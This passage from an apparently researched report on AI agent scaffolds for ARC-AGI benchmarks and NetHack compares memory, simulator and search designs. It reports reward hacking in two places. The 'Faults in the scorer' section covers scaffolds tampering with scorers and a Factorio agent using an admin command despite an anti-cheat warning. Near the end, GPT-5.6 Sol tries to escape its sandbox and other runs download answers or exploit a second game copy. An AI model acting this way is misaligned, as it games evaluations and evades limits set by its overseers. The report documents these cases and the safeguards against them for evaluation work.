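The 95% interval for the second gain runs from −1.44 to 7.35, so the true average effect could be zero. Individual results varied widely. One GPT-5.6 Sol scaffold's score on the 20 games rose from 29.24 to 53.56 after a revision to its memory and action limits. Another's fell from 43.95 to 21.99 as its cost dropped from $31.39 to $7.18 a game. Some of this variation is chance, since ten runs of one unchanged scaffold had a standard deviation of about 4 points.

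The models could leave a scaffold unchanged, but they changed it in all 54 revisions. Keeping whichever of the three versions scored best on the five feedback games would have raised the average gain on the other games to 4.53 points (interval 0.81 to 8.68). Lehmann and Vahdati devised this rule after seeing the results, so it needs a new test. *HERO* (2026), which reruns Meta-Harness with GPT-5 as the proposer, similarly keeps the starting scaffold if no candidate scores higher.

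Some models also built better scaffolds than others. Claude Opus 5 at its "xhigh" effort setting averaged 39.95 on the 20 games after two revisions, while a scaffold developed under human direction reached 100 on every public game with the same model and setting. GPT-6 Astra's self-built scaffolds scored between 92.6 and 97.6, but the model also scored 99.9 with the Provider Adapter.

### Poetiq on ARC-AGI-2

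Poetiq, the company Fischer co-founded, applied an automated search to ARC-AGI-2. Its "Meta-System" produces scaffolds made of code, prompts and data. In the interview, Fischer declined to explain how the system works.

Poetiq has published the code for one of the products, its ARC solver, with several configurations and instructions for running it on models from different providers. The solver is a refinement loop, a method covered in an earlier section. According to Fischer, the Meta-System wrote the solver's prompts, including the worked examples. One of those examples is wrong and the company left it in, so it's plausible that nobody edited the text afterwards. But outsiders can't check how much of the remaining design came from the search, how many candidates the search tried or what it started from.

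These are the main results:

| System | ARC-AGI-2 set | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro alone | Semi-private | 31% | |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | Semi-private | 45% | $77.16 |
| Poetiq with Gemini 3 Pro | Semi-private | 54% | $30.57 |
| Poetiq, first public result | Public | 61% | |
| Poetiq with GPT-5.2 | Public | 75% | |

ARC Prize verified the 54%, the highest score of any refinement system at the end of 2025. The best ordinary model on its list, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) gives the 31% baseline for Gemini 3 Pro and the costs in the table. The 23-point gain is large, and the solver can't have memorised the answers because the puzzles were hidden.

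The 61% comes from Aigazine, a news site, which describes the scaffold as combining Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. ARC Prize mentions only Gemini 3 Pro for the verified run, so the 7-point drop on the hidden set may come partly from a different choice of models. It may also reflect chance or a solver that suited the public puzzles better.

#### How far the solver transfers

Poetiq claims that a scaffold keeps working when a new model replaces the old one. The best evidence is that its solver scored 75% with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, a result repeated in a press release the next month (Poetiq, 2026). GPT-5.2 came out after the solver, and Poetiq made no adjustments for it, according to The Decoder. GPT-5.2 alone scored 52.9% at x-high effort on the closely matched semi-private set, so the solver added roughly 22 points, close to its gain with Gemini 3 Pro. But Poetiq ran the 75% test itself, on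 public puzzles.

TechTalks also describes runs with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. With Grok 4 Fast, the solver rivalled much more expensive models, and with an open GPT-OSS model it cost less than a cent per puzzle. These comparisons mostly measure accuracy relative to cost. Measuring transfer would require comparing each model with and without the solver on the same puzzles.

Poetiq concedes that the ARC solver is specialised, but says that the Meta-System can produce new scaffolds for other kinds of task. Fischer's example is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, on which a Poetiq system scored 55% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53.1%. This supports the idea that the search works on more than one task, but Fischer did not name the underlying models, so the gain over those models alone is unknown.

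None of these results show that automated search beats design by hand. Land's hand-designed solver scored 76.1% on the same public set with three models, including GPT-5.2. The advantage over ordinary models was also short-lived. Imbue reports that by February 2026 an updated Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6%, at $13.62 a puzzle.

### What a search costs

A search costs roughly the number of candidates times the number of tasks times the cost of one run. Testing 60 scaffolds on 100 puzzles takes 6,000 runs. Moghe and Chin's best scaffold costs $0.62 a puzzle, which would make the total $3,720. At Poetiq's $30 a puzzle, it would be $180,000. Neither total includes the cost of the proposer's input and output tokens.

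Actual costs vary just as widely. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) reports spending about $44 on one AFlow search with the recommended settings. Lehmann and Vahdati's study, including the tests, cost at least $18,129, or about $670 for each of the 27 scaffolds they followed. Fischer said that Poetiq's optimisation for Humanity's Last Exam cost less than $100,000.

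A developer pays for the search once, so its cost per question falls as the scaffold is used more. Spread over 1,000 questions, a $44 search adds 4.4 cents to each. On a benchmark of 120 puzzles, the search can easily cost more than the final test, but published costs per puzzle normally exclude it. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) proposes reporting the cost of every search and comparing methods on equal budgets.

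*Task-CoEvolve* (2026) reduces the amount of testing by running each candidate on only some of the tasks. It favours tasks whose results have varied most, because a task that every scaffold solves, or that none solves, doesn't help choose between them. It then uses this sample to estimate each candidate's score on the full set.

### Faults in the scorer

A scaffold is code that can act directly, whereas a prompt can only influence what the model writes. A candidate scaffold could store the answers to the puzzles used in the search, download published solutions or change the function that counts correct cells. Any of these would raise its score and make the search more likely to keep it.

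In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) searched real runs of several self-improving agents for edits that produce illusory gains or break rules, such as limits on what the agent may access. They consistently found such edits, which often survived in the series of versions that led to the best agent.

Prime Agent gives an example from Factorio, a game about building factories. The agent found that an administrator's command could place resources directly inside machines. It used the command despite an automatic reminder not to cheat, then saved the trick as a reusable skill.

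Several safeguards make it harder for a search to overfit to its training tasks. Lee and colleagues checked their TerminalBench-2 scaffolds for text copied from particular tasks. In *ModularRSI* (2026), the coding model's prompt includes the warning that "a change that only rescues one named task is worthless here". In *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), the optimiser receives full logs for one set of tasks and only an average score for a second. A separate server runs the final test on a third set and returns nothing to the optimiser.

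Hidden tasks can expose a scaffold that has stored answers, but not a trick that works everywhere, such as the Factorio command, which would raise the score in any new factory. Karten and colleagues therefore recommend restricting the commands an agent can use, checking the state of the game independently and keeping a record so that people can remove contaminated skills.

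## Keeping a record over many turns

An ARC-AGI-2 puzzle fits in one prompt, but a game of ARC-AGI-3 can take hundreds of actions, and each action produces at least one new board of 64 by 64 cells. At one token per cell, a board takes 4,096 tokens, so 500 actions produce about two million. Some models can now read a million tokens or more in one call, but long prompts are expensive, and models tend to perform worse as their prompts grow, an effect known as context rot.

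A fixed model retains nothing between calls, so any earlier information about a game must be included again in its context, the text it receives in the current call. If the scaffold drops an observation from the context without keeping a copy, that observation is lost to the model.

*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accessed information, which is in the context, from accessible information, which the agent can look up with a tool. At action 300, the board from action 12 may be gone from the context but still saved in a file. The file can be much larger than the context, but it helps only if the agent can find the right part of it.

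When the context fills up, a scaffold can delete the oldest messages (truncation) or replace the conversation with a shorter version, such as a summary (compaction). It can also store notes or a complete log outside the context.

### OpenAI's test of two settings

In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why its model GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on ARC-AGI-3 even though it had finished commercial games such as Pokémon FireRed. Much of the poor performance came from how the official harness handled the conversation.

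The harness deleted Sol's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again on every turn. Suppose that understanding a game takes 5,000 tokens of reasoning and choosing each move takes 1,000. A model that starts over each turn writes 6,000 tokens per action, while one that keeps its reasoning writes 6,000 for the first action and about 1,000 for each later one.

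The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, which is room for at most 42 boards. Fox and colleagues' agent took a median of 157 and 213 actions to finish two of the shortest games it regularly completed. The oldest messages come from the tutorial level, and later levels combine what earlier ones introduced, so the harness first deletes lessons that the model will probably need again.

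OpenAI ran the public games again through its Responses API, which can carry a model's reasoning over from one call to the next. It also replaced truncation with compaction. The new limit was 175,000 tokens, about the same length as before because boards use roughly one token per character. At max effort, Sol's score on the public set rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. Sol also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

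The model and the games were the same in both conditions, so the harness accounts for the 25-point gain. Chance is unlikely to explain it, since repeated runs of one scaffold in Lehmann and Vahdati's study had a standard deviation of only about 4 points. But OpenAI gives no score with only one setting switched on, so it is unclear how much each contributed. It does report that Sol thought for less time before each action once it could see its earlier reasoning, and that compaction helped in longer runs by letting it retain what it had learned.

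The Decoder compared the 38.3% with the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. That comparison doesn't show which model plays better, because the Opus score comes from the semi-private games and the official harness.

### The same model in two harnesses

ARC Prize reports ARC-AGI-3 scores under two conditions, which differ mainly in what the model can carry from one call to the next. According to the *Official Testing Policy*, the Standard harness lets the model choose what notes to keep. The Provider Adapter can add compaction and "opaque reasoning state", which preserves the model's private reasoning between calls without showing it to the tester.

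The first model with published scores for both was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games at several levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Gap in points | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,317 | $18,147 |
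| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,098 | $17,332 |

News reports usually quote the best score from each harness, 62.7% and 99.9%, but these come from different effort levels. When both harnesses use the same effort level, the gap ranges from 36 points at max effort to 60 points at medium.

In the Standard harness, more reasoning raised the score and cut the cost. Astra reasoned for longer about each action but needed fewer actions, and therefore fewer calls. With the Provider Adapter, the effort level made little difference. The four scores are within 1.5 points of each other, which is less than one of the 55 games is worth, and each comes from a single run.

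TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* also reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none. That setting should leave little private reasoning to preserve, so most of the score probably depends on how the adapter handles the rest of the conversation, although Astra may also have written some of its thinking into its visible replies.

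ARC Prize also compared the two harnesses on 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra had solved in both. This comparison leaves out the games in which Astra got stuck in the Standard harness, and the adapter still used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.66 times as fast.

Some reports, including TNW's, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the semi-private games. TNW also points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, so using the same harness for both models reduces the gap from about 92 points to about 55.

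The results that ARC Prize released in December show large gaps for other models too:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100.0% | 29.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

Faisal gives both scores for the OpenAI and Google models, but only the Standard score for Claude Fable 5.2. Fable's 97.7% is from ARC Prize's list of results, which doesn't name the harness, but it must be a Provider Adapter score because Fable's Standard score is lower. Neither source states the effort levels, so the pairs may not match as closely as those for GPT-6 Astra.

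With the adapter, the three models score within 2.5 points of each other and close to the maximum, so the games barely distinguish between them. In the Standard harness their scores are 31 points apart, and Claude Fable 5.2 leads instead of GPT-6.2 Astra, possibly because this harness relies on the model's own notes. A model that understands a game but writes poor notes will do badly there, and the adapter may hide that weakness.

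### A complete log that the agent can search

Notes and summaries require the model to choose what to keep before it is clear what will matter. PRO-LONG, which Fox and colleagues at Duke University published in July 2026, avoids this choice by keeping everything. It won first place in the paper track of ARC Prize 2026, according to Faisal.

PRO-LONG is a small addition to existing coding agents, mainly OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. After each action, the scaffold adds an entry to a text file. The entry contains the action number, level, attempt and score, the agent's summary of its plan, the action itself and the resulting board. The scaffold never shortens or deletes these entries. The agent searches the file with standard commands or its own Python code, then writes a list of up to 20 actions. The scaffold carries them out and calls the agent again.

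Here is an invented example of what a full log makes possible. At action 40, the agent steps on a grey tile, sees no change nearby and notes that grey tiles do nothing. At action 300, a closed door blocks its way. A summary would contain only the mistaken note, but the log still has the boards from before and after the step:

```python
before, after = board(39), board(40)   # read from the log
for row in range(64):
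    for col in range(64):
        if before[row][col] != after[row][col]:
            print(row, col, before[row][col], after[row][col])
```

The program might print a group of cells at the far edge of the board, where a door opened when the agent stepped on the tile. The agent can then look for a grey tile on the current level. Searching the log takes no actions, whereas learning what the tile does again by experiment would take extra actions and lower the score.

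Frieder's competition agents, described in an earlier section, keep files that mainly hold conclusions about a game, while PRO-LONG stores observations that an agent can use to draw new conclusions.

### How much the log added

Fox and colleagues measured the effect of the log by comparing PRO-LONG with the same coding agent without the log. The control agent received the current board in its prompt on each turn. It could also run code and save notes, boards and programs in its own files, so it was much better equipped than an agent in ARC Prize's minimal harness. Both agents played the 25 public games with at most 500 actions per game.

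The log raised the score by an average of 18.0 points across GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5. Individual gains ranged from 15.7 to 21.0 points. GPT-5.5, which played every game five times, averaged 41.2% with the log and 24.0% without it.

A small part of the gain may come from how the agent receives the board. The control agent's score rose by 3.0 points when it fetched the board with a tool instead of receiving it in the prompt. Two of the models were released after the public games and may have trained on them, but that applies to both conditions.

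The log made little difference in games such as sb26 and cd82, where the current board shows most of what the player needs. It helped most where the rules only become clear over many moves. In m0r0, where the player steers two blocks through a maze at once, GPT-5.5 scored 100% in all five runs with the log and averaged 34.2% without it. In g50t, the player can rewind time to create a "ghost" that repeats the previous path, and later levels need several ghosts to hold switches open. Some logs of this game exceeded 320,000 lines. If most of those lines are rows of a board, that is about 20 million characters, or about 80 times what fitted in the agent's context. GPT-5.5 still averaged 56.3% on the game.

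### Searching with code

Fox and colleagues then gave GPT-5.5 the log but limited the tools it could use:

| Tools | Score |
|---|---|
| Reading files | 23.1% |
| Reading and text search | 27.2% |
| Reading, text search and Python | 38.3% |
| All of these, plus tools for writing and editing files | 41.2% |

An agent that could only read the log did no better than the control agent, which had all the tools but no log. To benefit from the full history in the log, the agent also needed a way to pick out the relevant parts without loading millions of tokens into its context.

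Python gave the largest single improvement, 11.1 points. Some of that gain may be unrelated to the log, because Python also lets an agent measure shapes on the current board or simulate moves. Running an agent with neither the log nor Python would help separate the two effects, but Fox and colleagues don't report that test.

The agent's choice of tools also changed when it had the log. Without it, GPT-5.5 used 59.2% of its tool calls to manage its own files, where it saved things it might need later, and 40.8% to analyse the game with code. With the log, file management fell to 19.1% and code analysis rose to 60.6%, while searching the log made up the remaining 20.3%.

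### Less context and no notes

If the log serves as memory, the agent should need less context. Codex normally compacts the conversation when it reaches 244,000 tokens. Fox and colleagues lowered this limit in stages to 64,000, enough for about 15 boards. Without the log, the score fell at each stage. With the log, it was 44.3% at the lowest limit and 41.2% at the usual one, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

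Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gave a similar result in a much simpler agent with only one tool. Cutting its limit from a million tokens to 100,000 changed the score by at most 0.3 points with the log and lowered it by more than five points without the log. Each reduced limit had only one run, but the same pattern appeared with both models.

The shorter context nearly halved GPT-5.5's input, from 46.4 million tokens per game to 24.3 million, but the total cost stayed about the same. OpenAI charges only a tenth of the normal price for cached input, which is input it has recently processed and stored. Compaction rewrites the conversation, so less of the next prompt matches what OpenAI has stored. Full-price input rose from 1.3 million to 2.3 million tokens, and output rose from 0.2 million to 0.4 million.

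Another experiment tested the value of the agent's own files by deleting them after every call:

| Agent's own files | With the log | Without the log |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 41.2% | 24.0% |
| Deleted after every call | 40.7% | 19.9% |

Deleting the files lowered the control agent's score by about four points and barely changed the score of the agent with the log. Fox and colleagues conclude that extra places to store notes add little once the agent has a full log. But the log contains the agent's plans and earlier analyses, so this result doesn't quite show that notes are useless. A log with only actions and boards would be a stricter test.

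A long record seems to help. The agent did worse with a log of only the last 25 actions than with the full history.

### Variation between runs and cost

GPT-5.5's results on the same game varied a lot from run to run. It averaged 41.2% with the log, but taking the best of five runs for each game raises that to 60.1%. That adds 18.9 points, slightly more than the log added for this model. Comparing one scaffold's best@5 score with another's single-run score could therefore make a useless change look as valuable as PRO-LONG.

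The advantage over the control agent grew as Fox and colleagues took the best result from more runs. They suggest that the log makes it possible to solve some games that the control agent would hardly ever solve. Greater variation between runs could also explain part of this growth, because it raises best@k.

Fox and colleagues express cost in "billed tokens", which weight each kind of token by its price. For GPT-5.5 the formula is

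billed tokens = uncached input + 6 × output + 0.1 × cached input

With the usual context limit, this came to 7.1 million billed tokens per game. At $5 per million, a game costs about $36 and a run of all 25 games about $890.

PRO-LONG scored about as well as the specialised scaffolds described in the next section, at a lower cost. With Claude Opus 4.6, it scored 3 points higher than Arcgentica. With GPT-5.5, it scored 4 points lower than WorldModeler, which used 5.8 times as many billed tokens. With Fable 5, it reached 82.1% on best@2, compared with 84.4% for Schema, which used 4.2 times as many billed tokens.

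The limit of 500 actions lowered Fable 5's score. With a limit of 2,000, PRO-LONG scored 94.6% in one run, which cost $1,500. Repeating some of the games and keeping the better results raised the score to 97.4% and the total cost to $1,750. A few hard games accounted for most of the cost. The game bp35, which only two of fourteen human testers had solved, cost $298.

### Learning across games of NetHack

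NetHack is a much longer game, in which the player explores a dungeon of more than 50 levels, fights monsters and has to find food. One game can take over 10,000 actions, and death ends it permanently. Fox and colleagues used it to test whether a log from earlier games would help an agent in later ones.

The score comes from BALROG, a set of game tests for language models. It converts the deepest dungeon level and the highest experience level that the agent reached into the share of human games won from that point. A score of 20% means that about one in five people who got that far won the game.

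Each agent played five games in a row, a sequence that Fox and colleagues call a lifetime. PRO-LONG kept its log from one game to the next. The control agent could save notes, and its prompt told it to use what it had learned in earlier attempts. The table shows the best score within each lifetime, averaged over all lifetimes:

| Model | Lifetimes per condition | With the log | Without the log |
|---|---|---|---|
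| GPT-5.6 | 10 | 24.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 15 | 11.3% | 5.1% |

A best-so-far score can only stay the same or rise, even if the agent learns nothing, so the comparison with the control agent matters more than the rise itself. In the first game, when there was no history to search, the log helped only a little. By the fifth, the average best score was about twice as high with the log as without it. Several lifetimes with the log began with one or two games below 5% and later reached 20% to 40%, while most of those without it stayed near the bottom.

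All five games in a lifetime use the same seed, the number from which NetHack generates its dungeon, so an agent with a log can look up where the stairs were last time or which monster killed it. Some of the improvement may come from knowing that dungeon rather than from greater skill at NetHack. A sixth game in a new dungeon would help to distinguish the two.

This also affects comparisons with published high scores. The best lifetime with the log reached 40.8%, about double the highest published score for a single game, GPT-6 Astra's 20.6%. But Astra had to play each game without any log of earlier ones. It is fairer to compare Astra's score with PRO-LONG's best first game, which scored 25.7% with GPT-5.6. That is still higher than any published single-game score, though it was the best of ten first games and Astra's was the best of five.

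## Writing and testing a simulator of an unfamiliar game

PRO-LONG's log records what happened after each move an agent made. To plan well, the agent also needs to know what would happen after moves it hasn't tried. It can write a program, called a world model, that predicts the game's response to each action, and test its plans there before acting in the game. Moves in the program don't count towards RHAE.

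### The steps in one game

In m0r0, one of the 25 public games, the player steers two blocks through a maze at the same time. Agents that build simulators go through the steps below, but the details are simplified and partly invented.

The agent starts with a board of 4,096 numbers. It writes a parser, a function that groups neighbouring cells of one colour and turns the board into a short description, here the positions of two blocks and a set of wall squares. Then it presses a few keys. Suppose that in open space each key moves both blocks one square in the same direction. The agent doesn't yet know what walls do, and guesses that a wall in front of either block stops both:

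```python
STEP = {"up": (-1, 0), "down": (1, 0),
        "left": (0, -1), "right": (0, 1)}

def predict(blocks, key, walls):
    dr, dc = STEP[key]
    moved = [(r + dr, c + dc) for r, c in blocks]
    if any(square in walls for square in moved):
        return blocks
    return moved
```

To test this function, the agent runs it on every recorded move and compares the predictions with what happened. The first six moves match. On the seventh, one block was against a wall, so the function predicts that neither moves, but the recording shows that the other block did. The agent replaces the last three lines, so that each block stops separately:

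```python
    return [old if new in walls else new
            for old, new in zip(blocks, moved)]
```

It then replays all seven moves, because a correction for one move can spoil the prediction for another.

Suppose the agent thinks the level ends when the blocks meet. Under its first rule, the blocks always stay the same distance apart, so no plan could work. Under the corrected rule, it can hold one block against a wall while the other moves closer. A search program can look for the shortest plan by trying all one-move plans, then all two-move plans, and so on. There are almost 17 million sequences of 12 moves (4¹²), but a maze with 100 open squares allows at most 10,000 arrangements of two blocks. A search that skips arrangements it has already reached therefore finishes almost at once.

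The agent plays the resulting plan in the real game and compares each new board with the prediction. If a block unexpectedly vanishes when it lands on a coloured tile on the fifth move, the agent abandons the rest of the plan and revises the program to explain the tile. The agent may also have to revise its idea of the goal, because a program that predicts every board correctly could still produce useless plans if the goal is wrong. This would happen, for example, if the agent didn't know that the level ends only when each block reaches its own exit.

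Models often fail to combine such observations. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* calls one such failure "True Local Effect, False World Model". For example, an agent might correctly see that both blocks move left but wrongly conclude that they are a single object.

### WorldModeler

WorldModeler is an agent that follows this strategy under about 600 lines of instructions. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, built it around OpenAI's Codex. Codex starts each game with empty templates for three programs: an engine that predicts what each action does, a renderer that draws the predicted board, and a planner. It also receives some ready-made tools:

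- A verifier replays the recorded attempts in the simulator and requires all 4,096 cells of each predicted board to match.
- A second verifier checks that the planner can find a winning plan, inside the simulator, for levels the agent has already solved.
- A plan executor plays a plan in the real game and stops at the first board that differs from the prediction.

A program that stored every recorded board would pass the replay test but couldn't predict a new move, so WorldModeler also prompts Codex at regular intervals to replace special cases with shared rules. Because the test requires every cell to match, the agent has to account for details such as a bar at the edge of the board that shrinks with each move. This may lead it to discover that its moves are limited, but it may also spend a long time reproducing decoration.

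With GPT-5.5 at high effort, WorldModeler scored 58.12% on the 25 public games and finished 15. With GPT-5.4, it scored 41.29% and finished 8. On m0r0, GPT-5.5 finished all six levels in 2,441 actions and scored 67.33%, while GPT-5.4 needed 790 actions for the first level, never finished the second and scored 0.01%. But results on single games vary a lot, and on ft09 GPT-5.4 scored 100% while GPT-5.5 scored 57.80%.

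Each score comes from one playthrough, with a limit of 1,500 actions per level. For most levels, this is much higher than the official cut-off of five times the human action count. An agent that finishes a level that slowly earns very little for it but unlocks the next one, where it may do better.

Rodionov did not repeat runs that technical faults had cut short. Long runs are more likely to be interrupted and tend to be going badly, so replacing the interrupted runs would have removed low scores. Technical faults ended seven of GPT-5.5's ten unfinished games, so its score may be somewhat too low.

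The cost is hard to state in dollars because the experiments used ChatGPT Pro subscriptions at $200 a month. One subscription's weekly allowance covered two to eight games. ARC Prize's community list gives a cost of $400 for a July version that scored 99.0%, but that figure probably also reflects subscription prices. A similar agent with GPT-5.5, described below, played all 25 games using tokens worth more than $6,000 at OpenAI's list prices.

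### Specialist agents and compulsory tests

Arcgentica, from the start-up Symbolica, appeared on the day ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026. In its scaffold, an orchestrator assigns exploring, modelling, testing and planning to specialist subagents, which are separate runs of the model with their own contexts. According to Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the system scored 36.08% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.6 at high effort, for $1,005. It finished 7 games and 113 of 182 levels (later papers count 183). Symbolica compares this with 0.25%, for $8,900, for the same model at max effort without the scaffold.

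In *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, an online discussion of the result, Chollet called Arcgentica's prompts "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific". This means that Symbolica's engineers supplied part of the strategy that an agent is supposed to find for itself during the test. The gain may still be real, because a prompt can be specific to this kind of test without revealing how any one game works.

Dividing the work can also be expensive. DreamTeam, which has six fixed roles and a shared simulator, scored 38.1% at a cost of $18,000, according to ARC Prize's community list.

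Schema, released in July 2026, gives the agent custom tools and requires it to test its model of the game against the recorded history. The announcement, quoted in a Hacker News comment by westurner, reports 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. For the 99% result, if a game scored below 80 with one model, the developers ran it again with the other and kept the better score.

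This rule raises the average even if neither model improves. Suppose each model scores 100 on half its runs and 40 on the other half, an average of 70. Half the games score 100 on the first run, and the developers keep those scores. They repeat the other games, and half of those now score 100. The reported average becomes 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 40 = 85. Schema's 99% is therefore not comparable with WorldModeler's scores, which come from single playthroughs.

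### Removing the requirements one at a time

WorldModeler combines a simulator, repeated simplification and replay tests, so its score doesn't show which of them helped. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, therefore compared four versions of a simpler agent. The text version had to keep a written description of the game. The second also had to maintain a simulator and a planner. The third added prompts to simplify them, and the fourth added fixed templates and the replay tests. These are the scores from one run of the 25 public games in each condition:

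| Model and effort | Text only | Simulator | Simulator, simplified | Simplified and tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16% | 33.54% | 30.60% | 39.16% |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 40.67% | 44.72% | 53.10% | 53.72% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85% | 51.16% | 58.35% | 65.64% |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 72.51% | 69.70% | 73.09% | 74.78% |

Requiring a simulator by itself lowered the score in three of the four conditions, by almost 8 points in one. All four versions could run Python, so even the text-only agent could write a short program when needed. The experiment therefore measures the value of having to maintain a simulator throughout the game, which takes effort that could otherwise go into playing.

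The version with replay tests scored highest every time, but used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many price-weighted tokens as the text version. The templates and tests were added together, so either could explain the gain. Changing the model and its effort level had a larger effect than most of these requirements. The average score across the four versions rose from 34.36% with GPT-5.4 at high effort to 72.52% with GPT-5.5 at xhigh.

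Rodionov then ran updated forms of the first and last versions on GPT-5.6 Sol. At xhigh effort, the agent with replay tests scored 98.97% and the text-only agent scored 92.34%. At max effort, they scored 98.77% and 95.97% respectively, and both finished every level. The text-only agent did so with 41% fewer actions than the human baselines combined and at less than a third of the other agent's token cost.

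Across both experiments, the agent with replay tests beat the text-only agent in all six comparisons. If the two were equally good, the chance of this would be 1 in 64, so the advantage is probably real. Its size is much less certain, because Lehmann and Vahdati's repeated runs had a standard deviation of about 4 points and five of the six leads are under 7 points.

Instructions to test the simulator also don't stop an agent from getting stuck on a wrong idea. With GPT-5.5 at xhigh effort, the agent with replay tests scored 4.76% on the game r11l, while the text-only agent scored 90.56%. All ten human testers solved it. A simulator that fits everything seen so far can keep an agent refining the same theory when it should be trying something different. Rodionov suggests having agents keep several competing simulators, or choose actions that would prove their current one wrong.

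### Berman's agent with little instruction

In August 2026, Jeremy Berman, whose ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 systems are covered in an earlier section, released an agent that lets the model choose its own strategy. 新智元's *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Claude Opus 5 worked in Claude Code, an ordinary coding environment, with one command for taking actions and a file recording everything that had happened. The prompt did not ask for a parser, a simulator or a search program.

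Opus 5 scored 96.2% in one run without internet access, finishing 24 of the 25 public games. With two tries per game, it scored 99.3%. The single run cost about $540, or $22 a game. Opus 5 wrote 269 programs, totalling almost 12,700 lines. It wrote parsers in all 25 games and search functions in 23, but working simulators in only 9.

The difference between 23 and 9 suggests that many games don't need a complete simulator. For example, an agent that can see which squares are open can search for a route without predicting every cell of the next board. Writing code also made the run cheaper than reasoning through each move, because Opus 5 could reuse functions and carry out a sequence of actions at once.

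Berman ran the same set-up with Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol at xhigh effort. Sol scored 73.7% and took about three times as many actions as Opus 5. In 7 of the 25 sessions, Sol tried to get out of the sandbox, the closed environment in which the agent runs, to look for answers online, which Opus 5 never did.

Other agents have succeeded in similar attempts. While developing WorldModeler, Rodionov found that a GPT-5.5 run had apparently downloaded a record of the game dc22. An older GPT-5.4 run seems to have opened a second copy of its game and tried moves there without using up actions, so it had a perfect simulator without writing one. Agents with fewer constraints were more likely to do such things, so a scaffold that prescribes little needs particularly good isolation. Rodionov discarded the results from these early versions.

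*I Played ARC-AGI-3 With My Own Method* (Kai, 2026) reports a partial outside test of Berman's software, which won two of three games when run unchanged. Kai is an AI assistant whose user, Daniel Miessler, reviewed the post. A second prompt, written without seeing Berman's, told the agent to state each belief as a claim with an experiment that could refute it. With this prompt, the agent won 18 of the 25 public games, and the other seven ended when the sandbox reached its one-hour limit. Three control games are too few to tell which prompt is better, but the agent clearly didn't depend on Berman's exact wording.

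### NVIDIA's AVO

The chip company NVIDIA reached 100% on the public games without building its agent around a simulator. The agent, AVO (Agentic Variation Operators), came from work on GPU kernels, the small programs that run on graphics chips. In one project it ran for seven days and tried more than 500 ways to make a kernel faster. For ARC-AGI-3, NVIDIA kept the agent and changed the tools that connect it to its task.

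AVO has a memory that persists across contexts and a supervisor that suggests another approach when the main agent keeps repeating itself. The agent receives each board as text and learns by acting directly in the game. With Claude Opus 5, it finished all 183 levels in 6,624 actions. VISTA, an earlier scaffold whose design NVIDIA partly followed, needed 7,542 with the same model. Both used fewer actions than any of Rodionov's agents, the best of which needed 7,758 with a tested simulator and a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is notable because a simulator is supposed to save actions, and neither AVO nor VISTA was built around one.

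NVIDIA gives no cost and warns that the comparison with VISTA is not a controlled test, since the two systems differ in memory, in how they show the board and in other ways. Scores at this level no longer distinguish between designs. Tycho, by Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, which can have a second agent build the simulator, also has 100% on ARC Prize's community list, at a cost of $2,986.

### Do stronger models need the strategy spelled out?

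Set side by side, the results seem to show that scaffolds became less necessary as models improved:

| System | What the scaffold prescribes | Model | Public score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arcgentica | Specialist roles | Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.08% | $1,005 |
| WorldModeler | Simulator, replay tests, planner | GPT-5.5 | 58.12% | Subscription |
| Schema | Custom tools, test against history | Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | 99%, with reruns | |
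| Berman's agent | Very little | Claude Opus 5 | 96.2% | $540 |
| Berman's agent | Very little | GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | |
| AVO | Memory and a supervisor | Claude Opus 5 | 100% | |

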